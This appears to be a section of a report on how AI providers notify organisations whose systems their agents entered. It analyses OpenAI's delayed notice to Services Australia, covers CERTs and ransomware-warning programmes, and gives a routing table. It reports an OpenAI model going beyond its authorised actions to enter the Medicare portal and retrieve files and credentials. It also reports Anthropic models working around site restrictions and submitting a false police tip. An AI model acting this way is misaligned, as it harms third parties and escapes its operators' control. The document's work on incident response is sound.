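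The person who sees the software fail may not know why, so the AI company should also write and phone, using the contact details the customer supplied for the account. Çetin and colleagues think customer-supplied details are one reason why emails from the internet provider they studied worked so much better than those in studies that relied on registration records. Someone at the AI company also needs the authority to make exceptions, as the internet provider's staff did for ransomware. If an attacker is using the key, there is a strong case for cancelling it at once. If the key has only appeared on a public page, the company might give a hospital a few hours to prepare, at the risk that someone else uses the key first.

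A new key won't help for long if the intruder still has access to the computer where the owner keeps it. The attacker in the OALABS case had copied a developer's Claude installation, and someone who can do that once may be able to do it again. The provider should ask the owner to find out how the key leaked, or at least to store the new one elsewhere.

The provider can also close the attacker's account or stop its own agent. This ends the provider's part in the attack, but an attacker with stolen passwords can continue by hand or with another company's model. Closing the account also alerts the attacker, who may rush to use any remaining access. Where possible, the provider should contact the victim before closing the account, or at the same time.

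If the victim isn't a customer, the provider can't cut its connection or show it a warning, so it has to rely on companies that can. The service that issued a stolen credential can cancel it, and a hosting company can disconnect a server, though the company may delete evidence in the process. One of the German website owners suggested telling browser makers, who can warn visitors away from a dangerous site. Google's results suggest that this also gets owners' attention, but some owners complained that the warnings drove away customers and asked for a week's grace, which would have left visitors at risk. A browser warning wouldn't help a company whose customer database has been stolen.

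A provider could also threaten to publish the victim's name. Some researchers have suggested this for owners who ignore notices about weaknesses, but Hennig and colleagues recommend offering help instead, citing research in which pressure left people overwhelmed or led them to refuse. In the 2018 study, 27% of the quarantined customers asked for help, and 7% asked the provider to send a technician at their own expense. An AI company can't send a technician to every victim, but it can stay on the phone while an administrator searches the logs. If the company's own agent was the intruder, the company can offer to pay for an incident-response firm that the victim chooses.

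## Where the time goes: OpenAI's notice to Australia

The delay between an intrusion and its repair has five stages: detection, investigation, delivery, triage and fixing. Detection ends when the provider notices the intrusion, investigation ends when it sends a notice, and delivery ends when a person reads the notice. Triage ends when the recipient knows that the report is real and who should handle it. Outsiders can seldom time these stages because providers and victims don't publish most of the dates.

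OpenAI's notice to Services Australia is an exception. Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and an OpenAI agent got into its Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. On 23 November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case in parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, arranges them into a timeline. The table follows that timeline and uses Australian Eastern Standard Time.

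| Stage | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Agent enters the portal, 19 June, about 4 to 5 am | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, by 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Investigation | 12 August | OpenAI emails Services Australia, 10 September, 2.42 am | At least 29 days |
| Delivery | 10 September, 2.42 am | Staff find the email, 11 September, 2.12 pm | 35.5 hours |
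| Triage | 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff confirm the vulnerability, 15 September | About 4 days |
| Fixing | Under way by 14 September | – | Overlaps with triage |

The time from the intrusion to a confirmed report was 88 days, of which OpenAI's two stages took 83 (94%). The boundary between those two stages is uncertain because OpenAI may have found the incident some days before 12 August, but this doesn't affect the 83-day total.

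Some accounts date the intrusion to 18 June and put the delay at 84 days. The intrusion happened early in the morning on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in California, so both dates are right. The 84 days run from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email.

### Eighty-three days at OpenAI

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's statement. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it had trouble finding them and then took actions that OpenAI had not authorised, without any attacker directing it at Medicare.

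OpenAI did not notice the activity at the time, and began to search its old training and testing runs only after the Hugging Face intrusion, which it announced on 21 July. So 32 of the 54 days had passed before it had a reason to look, and the search then took up to 22 more. Three weeks is fairly quick for a search through billions of runs. The avoidable delay was the first 32 days, since OpenAI has said that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for an urgent review.

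The 29 days of investigation are harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew it had a victim. According to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), the company's reason was that it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. On 10 September, four weeks after recording the incident, it sent a five-paragraph email.

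### What the email contained

ABC News obtained the email, and ministers later released it. *Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization* (Landymore, 2026) quotes much of it. OpenAI notified the agency of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI Model activity". It said a model had found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. It recommended that the responsible team investigate the vulnerability, offered a briefing and supporting evidence, and signed the email "OpenAI Security Team".

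Parts of the notice are good. OpenAI admitted that its own model was responsible and described what the model had done in terms an administrator could check. It also named the affected statistics page and one report on it, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents. The quoted passages don't include the date of the intrusion, a request to keep logs, or any plan for publication. The signature doesn't name a person the agency could ask for.

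The opening may have done the most damage. OpenAI was telling a victim about an intrusion but presented the message as a vulnerability notification. The agency's staff then treated it as one, setting out to check "that the vulnerability is valid", and the chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, gave other executives an early warning of "a potential vulnerability". A team told about an intruder would check the logs instead, and would probably tell more senior people sooner. The tabled documents can't prove that a different first sentence would have changed this, but the agency's wording did follow OpenAI's.

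The email was also wrong, or at least out of date, about credentials. OpenAI's public statement on 28 September listed them among the things its model had retrieved from Services Australia. Unless OpenAI corrected this privately in the meantime, the agency went 18 days without knowing that it had passwords or keys to cancel.

### From the inbox to the prime minister's office

OpenAI wrote to an address that Services Australia provides for security tip-offs from the public. The notice did well compared with those in the experiments described earlier, because a person opened it. But Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher told reporters that someone checked the inbox only once a day and that many of the messages were hoaxes, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). The email arrived before dawn on a Thursday, and staff found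 it during their check on Friday afternoon.

Services Australia also has a 24-hour security operations centre. Its analysts were presumably on duty at 2.42 am on Thursday, and they worked on the case overnight the following Monday. A phone call that reached them would have cut the delivery stage from a day and a half to a few minutes. OpenAI could have made that call after sending the email, with no more information about the incident than it had already written down.

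Staff began triage on Friday, and the initial validation is dated Monday 14 September, after the weekend. They started to repair and harden the system that Monday, before they had finished checking. On Tuesday they confirmed the vulnerability with help from penetration testers, who attack an organisation's systems to find weaknesses. Services Australia informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the intelligence agency responsible for cyber security, the same day.

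Reports often stall like this, after someone has read them. *Behind the Curtain* interviewed 24 people at hosting providers about how their companies handle reports internally, which experiments on senders and wording can't show. A report to a hosting provider might wait in a queue even if nobody doubts it, because the company runs the servers while its customers run the websites on them. The staff who receive a report about one website may have no right to change it, and they have to decide whether the problem is theirs, their customer's, or serious enough to act on without the customer's consent.

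Government agencies have a similar division of work. At Services Australia, different people read the tip-off inbox and ran the statistics portal, which officials described as an old website. OpenAI addressed its recommendation to "the team responsible for the service", so whoever opened the email had to find that team. The staff also had reason to check the email before raising the alarm, because many messages in that inbox are hoaxes and the agency apparently had no security contact with OpenAI.

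Services Australia didn't take up the offer of evidence until 22 September, when it first contacted OpenAI for details. This was 12 days after the email and a week after the agency had confirmed the vulnerability. Until then, its staff had been reconstructing the event without OpenAI's records of it. OpenAI doesn't seem to have pressed the matter either, and later said that it should have kept the Australian agencies updated as it learned more.

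The news was also slow to reach senior levels of government. The Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on about 19 September, nine days after the email. This delay didn't hold up the repair, which was a job for technicians. But until then, the officials who could have asked whether OpenAI's agents had entered other government systems didn't know about the incident.

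Text messages from those days show that government staff also feared OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. OpenAI could have prevented this worry by stating in the email when, if at all, it planned to publish. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at a press conference in New York on 24 September, Australian time (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026), 14 days after the email and 97 days after the intrusion.

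### The other three bodies

By mid-August, OpenAI had found activity at three more Australian bodies in its review. The company notified them at different times, and in each case said its models had not accessed individuals' records.

| Body | What the models did, by OpenAI's account | Date OpenAI told it |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Gained non-public access, ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and overall statistics, wrote files | 10 September |
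| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and overall survey statistics | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Queried a public crime map and received settings, logs and website metadata | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Retrieved statistics that appear to have been public, and failed to get past access controls | 24 September |

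The New South Wales bureau waited about five weeks after the discovery for notice, and the Institute waited about six, until the day Albanese made the case public. OpenAI said the activity involving the Institute fell below its criterion for notifying because the access "seemed consistent with public access".

That follows OpenAI's rule, which concerns controls that a model got past, but a notice could still have helped the Institute. According to Information Age, the agent tried and failed to reach non-public medical data at the Institute, then moved on to the Medicare portal. If the Institute knew when the attempts happened, it could check whether they really failed. Its logs could also have shown what the agent was doing just before it entered Medicare. A provider that assesses each site separately can miss this, because the Institute's case looks trivial apart from the Medicare one.

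The four bodies belonged to three governments, so none of them could see the pattern unless OpenAI described it. The list had grown to at least five federal and state websites by 6 October, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) refers to a notice about a sixth.

### Criticism and apology

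Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had then given notice by "an email sent to just the public mailbox". He told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern". Defence Minister Richard Marles, who had met Altman earlier in September while acting as prime minister, said Altman didn't mention the incident. It isn't public whether Altman knew about it then, but the meeting shows that OpenAI had better ways to reach the Australian government than a tip-off inbox.

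The complaint about timing is fair, as the table shows, but the one about the mailbox is only partly fair. Services Australia set up the address for reports from outsiders, so someone who finds a weakness ought to use it, but OpenAI should have used other channels too. The government's own handling accounts for another five days between the email and the confirmation, and ministers said less about that delay.

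OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company admitted that it "should have handled" its response better and shared preliminary findings sooner. It offered the affected agencies technical support, credits from a $1 billion fund, and a taskforce on Australia that it expected to finish work by the end of the year.

A week later its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, but had since concluded that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He also promised to go through the right channels, so that several parts of a government would hear about an incident. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable".

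Kwon agreed with a suggestion from the committee that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. If so, the notice was worth sending even after 83 days, and a company that had kept quiet would have escaped the criticism. The Australian government is considering whether to make such reports compulsory, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome that. A few weeks earlier, after reports that its agents had used a wiki as a message board, the company had argued that the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting misbehaviour that appears in training, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The lack of a standard may explain some hesitation about what to publish, but it explains less about the 29 days, since in July OpenAI had told the makers of a software store about a flaw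 within a day.

### Was it a hack?

Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", and Marles said it had "scaled the fence". Others weren't sure the portal had restricted access much. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived copies of the portal and found that an upgrade in March 2025 had opened it to guests without an account. The website's own code used that guest access to request statistics, so the agent may only have done what the site was designed to let any visitor do. The files it wrote may have been chart images, which the portal had created for every visitor who asked for a chart since at least 2018. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought it "still unclear" whether the incident counted as a hack.

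The Record published this before OpenAI's statement of 28 September. An innocent visitor might see internal file names or cause the portal to save a picture, but the rest of OpenAI's account is hard to explain that way. OpenAI said that its model had run commands, retrieved credentials, reviewed source code and discovered a way to gain non-public access. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own model's misconduct, so the later account deserves more weight. But neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's logs, and they differ over what the agent wrote to the server. Albanese spoke of data in a database, while OpenAI spoke of files.

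It matters less to the person writing a notice than to a court whether the agent broke in or the portal was open to everyone. Services Australia needed to know if it was showing strangers its internal files or if the agent had broken in, and in both cases it had to close the hole and replace any exposed credentials. The sender can describe what the model did and let others decide whether to call it a hack. The sender shouldn't wait for that question to be settled, since in this case it was still open in October.

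### Anthropic's disclosure in October

At the Sydney hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had looked for cases of Claude interacting with Australian government systems without authorisation and found none. Three days later, on 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes what Claude had done on other real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. OpenAI had already blocked live internet access in the research environments involved.

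In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The case drew the most attention, though it involved no break-in. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's two months is shorter than the 83 days in the Medicare case, but the comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should, because a false tip is simple to explain and to undo. The police need to know which tip it was and that nobody should act on it, not why the model wrote it. A tip that had got past the filter could have taken up detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person, and each day of silence would have added to that risk. A provider can send such a notice as soon as somebody has read the transcript.

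Anthropic had moved faster with the three organisations whose systems Claude entered during security tests. The investigation stage took at most a week for the two it had contacted by the end of July, compared with at least 29 days for OpenAI with Services Australia. Both companies were slow to detect the compromises because neither was monitoring closely enough at the time. Once they had found the victims, they differed in how soon they were willing to notify them.

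### How fast attacks move

The Medicare agent stopped by itself, so the delay didn't give it more time inside the portal. But a delay could give more time to an attacker who uses a model on purpose. In one such case in Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, the attacker had full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, a mass theft of access tokens took 34 hours.

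Even the short stages of the Medicare case were long by comparison. The email went unread for 35.5 hours. If OpenAI had detected the token theft in its first minute and immediately emailed a mailbox checked as infrequently, the thief would have finished about an hour and a half before anyone read the message. The three-hour attack would have ended before the agency's working day began. Triage then took another four days, enough time to repeat the three-hour attack more than 30 times.

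Email can't interrupt attacks like these. The provider can slow them by closing the attacker's account, if its monitoring catches the activity in time. A phone call to on-duty staff might help in a 34-hour attack, but would seldom help in a three-hour one unless the provider already had the number and the person who answered was allowed to disconnect a system.

A notice that arrives after the attack is still useful, because much of the harm comes later. A thief has to sort stolen tokens, then sell them or try them on other systems, which leaves time to cancel them. That time may be days or weeks, so a provider that investigates for 29 days before sending notice will probably be too late.

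### An early notice or a complete one

OpenAI chose to send a complete notice and regretted it, but the choice was understandable. An early notice can be wrong. In the invented example of the 10,000 sessions, only 27% of the cases that a single AI reviewer flagged were real, so a provider that sent notices after the first flag would mostly frighten people who had nothing to fear. A true but vague notice can also do harm, for example by leading a small company to shut down its website for a week or a security team to search the wrong server. Each correction makes the provider look less reliable, and recipients who already suspect fraud may take the corrections as confirmation. A provider notifying more than 100 organisations also has to keep track of what it has told each of them. Once a notice is sent, the provider no longer controls who learns of it, so an unfinished account can become the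 public one.

A complete notice should also make triage easier, because the recipient has more information to check and fewer questions to ask. But it can't save more time than triage takes, which in the Medicare case was about four days. Even if OpenAI's 29 days of work had produced a notice so thorough that Services Australia could act on it within an hour, the agency would have saved only about four days of triage after a 29-day wait. Investigating before notifying saves time only if it shortens triage by more days than the investigation takes, which is unlikely once the investigation has run for more than a few days.

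Waiting didn't make the notice accurate either. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later account listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI might have caught this with more time, or Services Australia might have caught it in an afternoon, since the agency knew what was stored on its own server. A provider sees only its side of an intrusion. In the Hugging Face case, the two companies identified the intruder within a day of exchanging information, after OpenAI had failed to do so alone.

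Victims can also lose evidence before they are notified. If an organisation deletes its logs after 60 days, entries from 19 June would disappear on 18 August. A notice sent on 12 August would arrive in time to save them, but one sent on 10 September would be more than three weeks late. The danger from an unfixed vulnerability or a stolen key also grows with delay. If there were a 1% chance each day that someone else would use it, the chance over the 29 days between those notices would be 1 − 0.99²⁹, or about 25%. The 1% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure for the Medicare portal. But the early notice would be the worse choice only if the daily risk were tiny or a false alarm were very harmful.

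The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as early. Nobody sensible proposes that a provider should write to strangers based only on an AI reviewer's first flag, and few would now defend waiting until every question is closed. Within hours, a person can read one log and look for replies from the victim's server. The provider then knows enough to send a first message saying which system was affected, when, whose agent or customer was involved, and what it hasn't yet worked out. OpenAI had presumably got that far by 12 August, when its security team wrote up the Medicare incident. If it had sent a five-paragraph notice then, and every later stage had taken as long as it did, Services Australia would have confirmed the vulnerability on about 17 August.

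A longer wait makes sense in a few situations, though none of them takes a month to resolve. The provider may be unable to tell which organisation its agent entered, and a wrong guess would disclose one organisation's secrets to another. The victim may be a supplier that needs a day before hundreds of its customers hear the news. Or the intruder may be reading the victim's mail, so the provider has to find a phone number first.

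An early notice commits the provider to a second one. OpenAI promised a briefing if the agency asked for it, which left the next step to a team that had not yet decided whether the email was genuine. The provider could instead set a date for the next notice and write again then, even if it has learned nothing new. If its findings have changed, it should say so plainly, as in "We told you on 12 August that we had found no sign of stolen credentials. We have now found some, and these are the accounts." The person who sends that notice should also phone the agency.

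## Passing notices through CERTs and national authorities

Australia's cyber agency learned about the Medicare intrusion from Services Australia, although OpenAI could have told the agency directly. A national CERT, sometimes part of a larger cyber security agency, may know whom to call at an organisation that an AI provider has never dealt with.

### From the CERT's inbox to the victim

In a hypothetical example, a provider finds that its agent entered a server in Norway. The provider knows the server's network address and the time of the intrusion but not who uses the server, so it writes to the Norwegian CERT.

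When a CERT receives a report, an analyst opens a case and judges whether the report is real and how urgent it is. Many reports go no further. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,727 incident tips in the year to August 2025 and treated 429 of them, about a quarter, as incidents that needed its support. Some of the rest were probably real but too minor for a national body. A provider should therefore put the reason for urgency in the first line of its report, for example that the intruder may still have a working password.

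The report also needs a label showing how widely it may be shared. Security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels run from red (only the people who received the message) to clear (anyone). A provider that marks its report red as a precaution forbids the CERT to show it to the victim. The provider should state explicitly that the CERT may give the whole report to the affected organisation.

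Next, the CERT matches the address to an organisation. It may keep a register of organisations that have signed up for alerts, and its staff often know people at the country's internet providers. Some agencies also have legal powers. According to TechYes' *Cisa ransomware warning program*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) occasionally uses administrative subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval in advance, to find out whom to contact about vulnerable systems. An internet provider would probably refuse to give an AI company a customer's name. The organisation may also be in another country. If a Norwegian hosting company rents the server to a charity in Kenya, the Norwegian CERT has to find the charity itself or start again with its Kenyan counterpart.

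CERTs differ most in how they pass a report on. According to Romans in *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic*, CISA's field staff contact American victims and advise them on what to do, and CISA asks partner CERTs to notify foreign victims. Another CERT might forward the provider's email to an abuse contact, which the provider could have done itself. It's worth asking a CERT what it will do with a report.

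After notifying a victim, the CERT may check whether the victim has removed the intruder, though it usually has to rely on the victim's answer. The provider may hear nothing about this. DeGrazia reports in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that CISA gives researchers anonymised feedback on what came of their tips. That is useful to a researcher who sends hundreds of tips, but a provider with three victims needs to know which of them it should phone. The provider can ask the CERT to confirm by a set time that it has spoken to each victim, and the CERT can do so without revealing how the victim responded.

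### Advantages and failures

Victims can look up their national agency, speak to it in their own language and call it back on a published number. This removes many of the reasons people treat a stranger's notice as fraud, though some organisations suspected a scam even when CISA called. In the German study of hacked websites, emails from the government's CERT worked no better than emails from a university.

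A CERT can also see connections between victims. In the Australian case, a national agency with the full list of affected organizations could have compared their logs and warned similar organizations.

Coverage by national teams is uneven. The Shadowserver Foundation supports 201 national teams in 175 countries and territories (Shadowserver, 2026). It has also circulated data on computers in 226 countries infected with Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords, according to its *News & Insights*. If both counts treat territories the same way, at least 51 of those places had no national team that Shadowserver supports.

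Workload is a growing problem. On 3 November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months, because AI lets attackers find and exploit old weaknesses on a much larger scale. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. If it comes, a provider's report about an intrusion that has already ended will have to wait behind attacks in progress. Some campaigns already exceed what national centres can support, and Chen and van der Ham-de Vos found that researchers had responded by building their own systems for sending notices.

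CERTs also have little power to make private organisations act. When attackers began exploiting a serious flaw in GitLab, a program for storing software code, CISA ordered federal agencies on a Friday to secure their servers by Sunday. More than 1,000 servers still lacked the fix, which had been available for three weeks, but CISA could not order the private companies that owned some of them to act. Shadowserver's *Media Coverage* page of press reports includes the case.

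These weaknesses may help explain why, in the 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues, detailed notices sent directly to network contacts worked better than reports sent through CERTs. CERT programmes built around a single kind of warning are more promising.

### CISA's warnings before ransomware

Ransomware attackers usually spend hours or days inside a network before they encrypt its files. CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification Initiative aims to reach victims during that time. Security researchers, infrastructure companies and threat intelligence firms tell CISA that an attacker has gained access to a network, and CISA's field staff warn the victim.

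The programme sent more than 1,200 warnings in 2023, including over 150 to healthcare organisations, and CISA shared 294 of the alerts with 27 partner countries, according to Cybersecurity Dive. By August 2025 the total since late 2022 had passed 4,300, and CISA had also notified more than 60 national CERTs about organisations in their countries. The total implies an average of roughly 100 warnings a month in 2023 and 160 a month after that. CISA sent most warnings on the day the tip arrived, and the fastest took under an hour.

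CISA estimates that the warnings may have prevented $9 billion in damage, or about $2 million per warning. That figure is much less certain than the number of warnings. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many attackers would have gone on to lock the files, or how many victims would have caught them without a warning. There is stronger evidence from the first 60 or so organisations CISA warned in 2023. The agency confirmed that many of them had removed the intruder before losing any data.

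Even an hour can be too long to pass on a warning. DeGrazia notes that some attackers gain control of an organisation's main administrator accounts eight or nine minutes after getting in. But the warning can still arrive before they lock or copy anything, and most of the harm occurs when they do.

Much of the programme depended on its lead, David Stern. Cybersecurity Dive reported that he resigned on 19 December 2025 after the Department of Homeland Security told him to take a job at the disaster agency FEMA in Boston or leave. The total of 4,300 dates from before he left, so it doesn't show whether CISA has kept up the pace.

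By June 2025, CISA had lost more than a third of its staff within months, along with over a dozen senior leaders, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). In its four-year strategy, published in October 2026, CISA promised deeper partnerships, but it was "still recovering from major workforce cuts", according to *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA still had an acting chief in November, when senior leaders received an internal memo with a new set of priorities to apply to every decision.

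A provider should still send CISA its American cases, but it should also call the victims itself. In 2024, a tip to CISA might have seemed enough.

### Alerts for organisations that sign up

Britain's Early Warning service collects contact details in advance so that the NCSC knows whom to notify. An organisation registers its network addresses, its domain names and the people who should get alerts, which the NCSC's *Early Warning* page says takes five minutes. The NCSC then emails those people when it learns of malicious activity involving one of the addresses. The service is free to any organisation based in the UK.

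By the NCSC's 2025 review, 13,178 organisations had enrolled and the service had sent 316,343 alerts, according to HSToday's *UK Cyber Threat Landscape 2025*. That averages 24 alerts per organisation, enough that one about a real break-in could get lost among routine ones. The NCSC also writes individual notices about particular incidents. It sent 542 in the year covered by its 2024 review, up from 258 the year before, and almost half concerned attackers preparing to use ransomware, according to NCSC's *Risk facing UK widely underestimated* (2024). An AI provider's report belongs with these individual notices because it also concerns a particular incident.

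Early Warning reaches only a small part of the economy, since Britain has well over a million employers. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* describes a voluntary pledge, launched in 2026, that commits signatories to register. The pledge is aimed mainly at medium-sized and large companies, so a shop or a village clinic will probably still have no contact on file.

Every day Shadowserver scans 3.7 billion internet addresses, runs decoy machines that record attacks, and takes over web addresses that malware uses to contact its operators, to identify infected machines. Shadowserver says it sorts the results by network and sends tens of thousands of free reports a day. More than 10,000 organisations receive them. National CERTs get the data for their whole country, so the operator of a network that never signed up may still learn of a problem if its CERT passes the report on.

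Other people can use this system too. The security site Senki describes a researcher who found a risky management service exposed on an internet provider's network and got it fixed with help from Shadowserver and national CERTs. Researchers who found more than 4 million machines that could relay other people's traffic did much the same in 2025. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos report contacting the owners of up to 14 domains themselves and leaving the rest to Shadowserver and CERTs.

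Shadowserver already reports on AI tools used in attacks. On 23 November 2026 it counted around 4,200 exposed copies of AI hacking frameworks, up from just under 3,700 a day earlier. Its reports label each copy, so an organisation may learn that somebody has installed one on its server. Most of the 4,200 may not have been attacking anyone, and Shadowserver recorded attack traffic from only about 80 addresses over two weeks. But a company that can't find out who installed the tool should treat the server as hacked. Such a report would have been useful to the owner of the hijacked server in the OALABS case.

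Shadowserver's daily reports suit problems that are visible from outside or that affect thousands of machines. They are a poor way to tell one hospital that an agent read its files, because the hospital may not subscribe and reports about its network may go to whoever maintains it. For a mass theft, Shadowserver can issue a one-off special report, as it did for the Rhadamanthys infections.

Shadowserver charges nothing for this. Since October 2022 it has depended mainly on paying partners, who get some influence over which threats it tackles first, and in July 2026 it was still looking for more partners. An AI company that expects to send it data could reasonably help fund the work.

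### Police notices after a takedown

Police often learn of many victims at once when they seize a criminal group's servers. On 12 November 2026 Europol announced that it and its partners had seized 235 servers and 257 domains used by three malware networks, and had found more than 6 million stolen credentials on them. It passed the victims' data to seven organisations, including Shadowserver, the Dutch national cyber centre and Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their email address appears in stolen data.

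Sharing the data with several services helps because each reaches different people. Shadowserver reaches network operators, while Have I Been Pwned reaches individuals. But many victims will find out only if they subscribe to one of the services or think to check.

The same operation removed the Gootloader malware from more than 100 servers, some of them hacked WordPress sites. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, and the US Justice Department linked it to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims. Shadowserver worked with internet providers and CERTs to find the infected systems and warn their owners. In March 2026, Microsoft seized 330 domains used by Tycoon 2FA, a service that sold phishing tools, and its partners notified more than 200 national CERTs. Police and companies can prepare lists of CERTs and draft notices weeks before a takedown. An AI provider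 can do the same before banning an attacker's account, if the response to the attack can wait that long.

### Arrangements made for AI

On 14 January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI and cyber security through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry, which also receives the ransomware tips. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the playbook's audience as AI providers, developers and organisations that use AI, and describes the sharing as voluntary. According to the law firm Alston & Bird's *CISA Releases the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, the playbook also sets out legal protections for the information companies share and describes how CISA uses it.

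GovFresh's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* fits a customer's misuse of a model well, since that is a familiar cyber incident with a new tool, but it fits incidents caused by a provider's own agent less well. It lists AI safety, including risks to human life, health and property, as outside its scope. OpenAI's intrusion into the Medicare portal was both a break-in and a failure of AI safety. Under the playbook, a company could report the break-in but would have to explain elsewhere why its model broke in. CISA promised periodic updates, and one should address this limit on the playbook's scope.

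The playbook also depends on a level of trust between companies and federal agencies that may no longer exist. According to an opinion article in CyberScoop, many companies hesitated to give federal agencies details of incidents after the 2021 ransomware attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline, because they feared regulators or leaks. Two months after the playbook came out, Kristi Noem, as Homeland Security Secretary, ended a council through which the agency had worked with industry. The legal protections for sharing information are also uncertain. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that in early November 2026 associations of infrastructure operators were pressing Congress to renew the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information for another ten years. A later section covers what such laws allow.

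A newer arrangement may come from a 2026 executive order. In June, Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) advised companies to follow a CISA "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" for guidance on the order, but this machine-generated vendor bulletin is weak evidence of what the clearinghouse does. If it works like other clearinghouses, it will collect indicators of compromise and distribute them widely. That helps people find out whether they were attacked, but it doesn't replace contacting known victims directly.

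Industry bodies called information sharing and analysis centres do similar work for a single sector, such as banking or health care. Members exchange warnings, usually without naming who was attacked. A provider that needs to notify a hospital could ask the health sector's centre whom to contact at the hospital, giving only the hospital's name at first.

Unlike CERTs, AI safety institutes are government bodies that test what models can do and how they behave. Britain's AI Security Institute is one example. An institute could help a CERT interpret an agent's log, or ask the provider whether the same model had behaved this way elsewhere. Providers shouldn't expect an institute to phone victims at night, but they could copy institutes into reports about their own agents, so that the institutes hear sooner than Australia's did in the Medicare case.

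After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a diplomatic channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel might be useful if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power station and Beijing suspected an attack by the American government. It would be too slow for telling a clinic in Chengdu to change a password.

### Which route to use

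A provider with victims in many countries needs a rule that its staff can apply on the first day. Usually the best choice is to contact the victim first, then the CERT. The rule in the table is based on the evidence from the notification experiments and the weaknesses of CERTs described above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Victim | First contact | National CERT |
|---|---|---|
| A known organisation with a working contact | The victim, by phone | Tell it the same day, and tell the victim you are doing so |
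| Known only by a network address | The hosting company and the CERT | Ask it to identify the victim and confirm contact within a day |
| Hundreds or thousands of organisations | CERTs and Shadowserver together | Give it its country's list, and phone the worst-affected victims yourself |
| Someone the government may persecute | The victim, through a channel the state doesn't control | Don't tell it |
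| A sensitive government body in a rival state | The provider's own government, so that the notice doesn't surprise it | Send the notice through the victim's CERT |
| A military or secret system | The provider's own national cyber agency, by phone | Let that agency choose the route |

Suppose an intruder used a provider's model to enter 60 organisations in 14 countries, and the provider can name 52 of them. Contacting those 52 at two hours each takes 104 hours, or about three working days for five people. The provider passes the other eight cases to hosting companies and CERTs on the first morning. Sending a short email to each of the 14 countries' CERTs takes an afternoon, and the CERTs can then warn victims at the bottom of the phone list before the callers reach them. Callers should start with the organisations where the intruder may still have access.

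The right CERT is normally the one in the victim's country, even if the victim's server is elsewhere. A German clinic that rents a server in Ireland should hear from Germany's CERT. If the provider doesn't know a country's CERT, the provider's own national agency can pass the report on. A single tip to CISA can reach dozens of partner CERTs this way, but it adds a step, and that step apparently failed when researchers relied on US-CERT in 2016.

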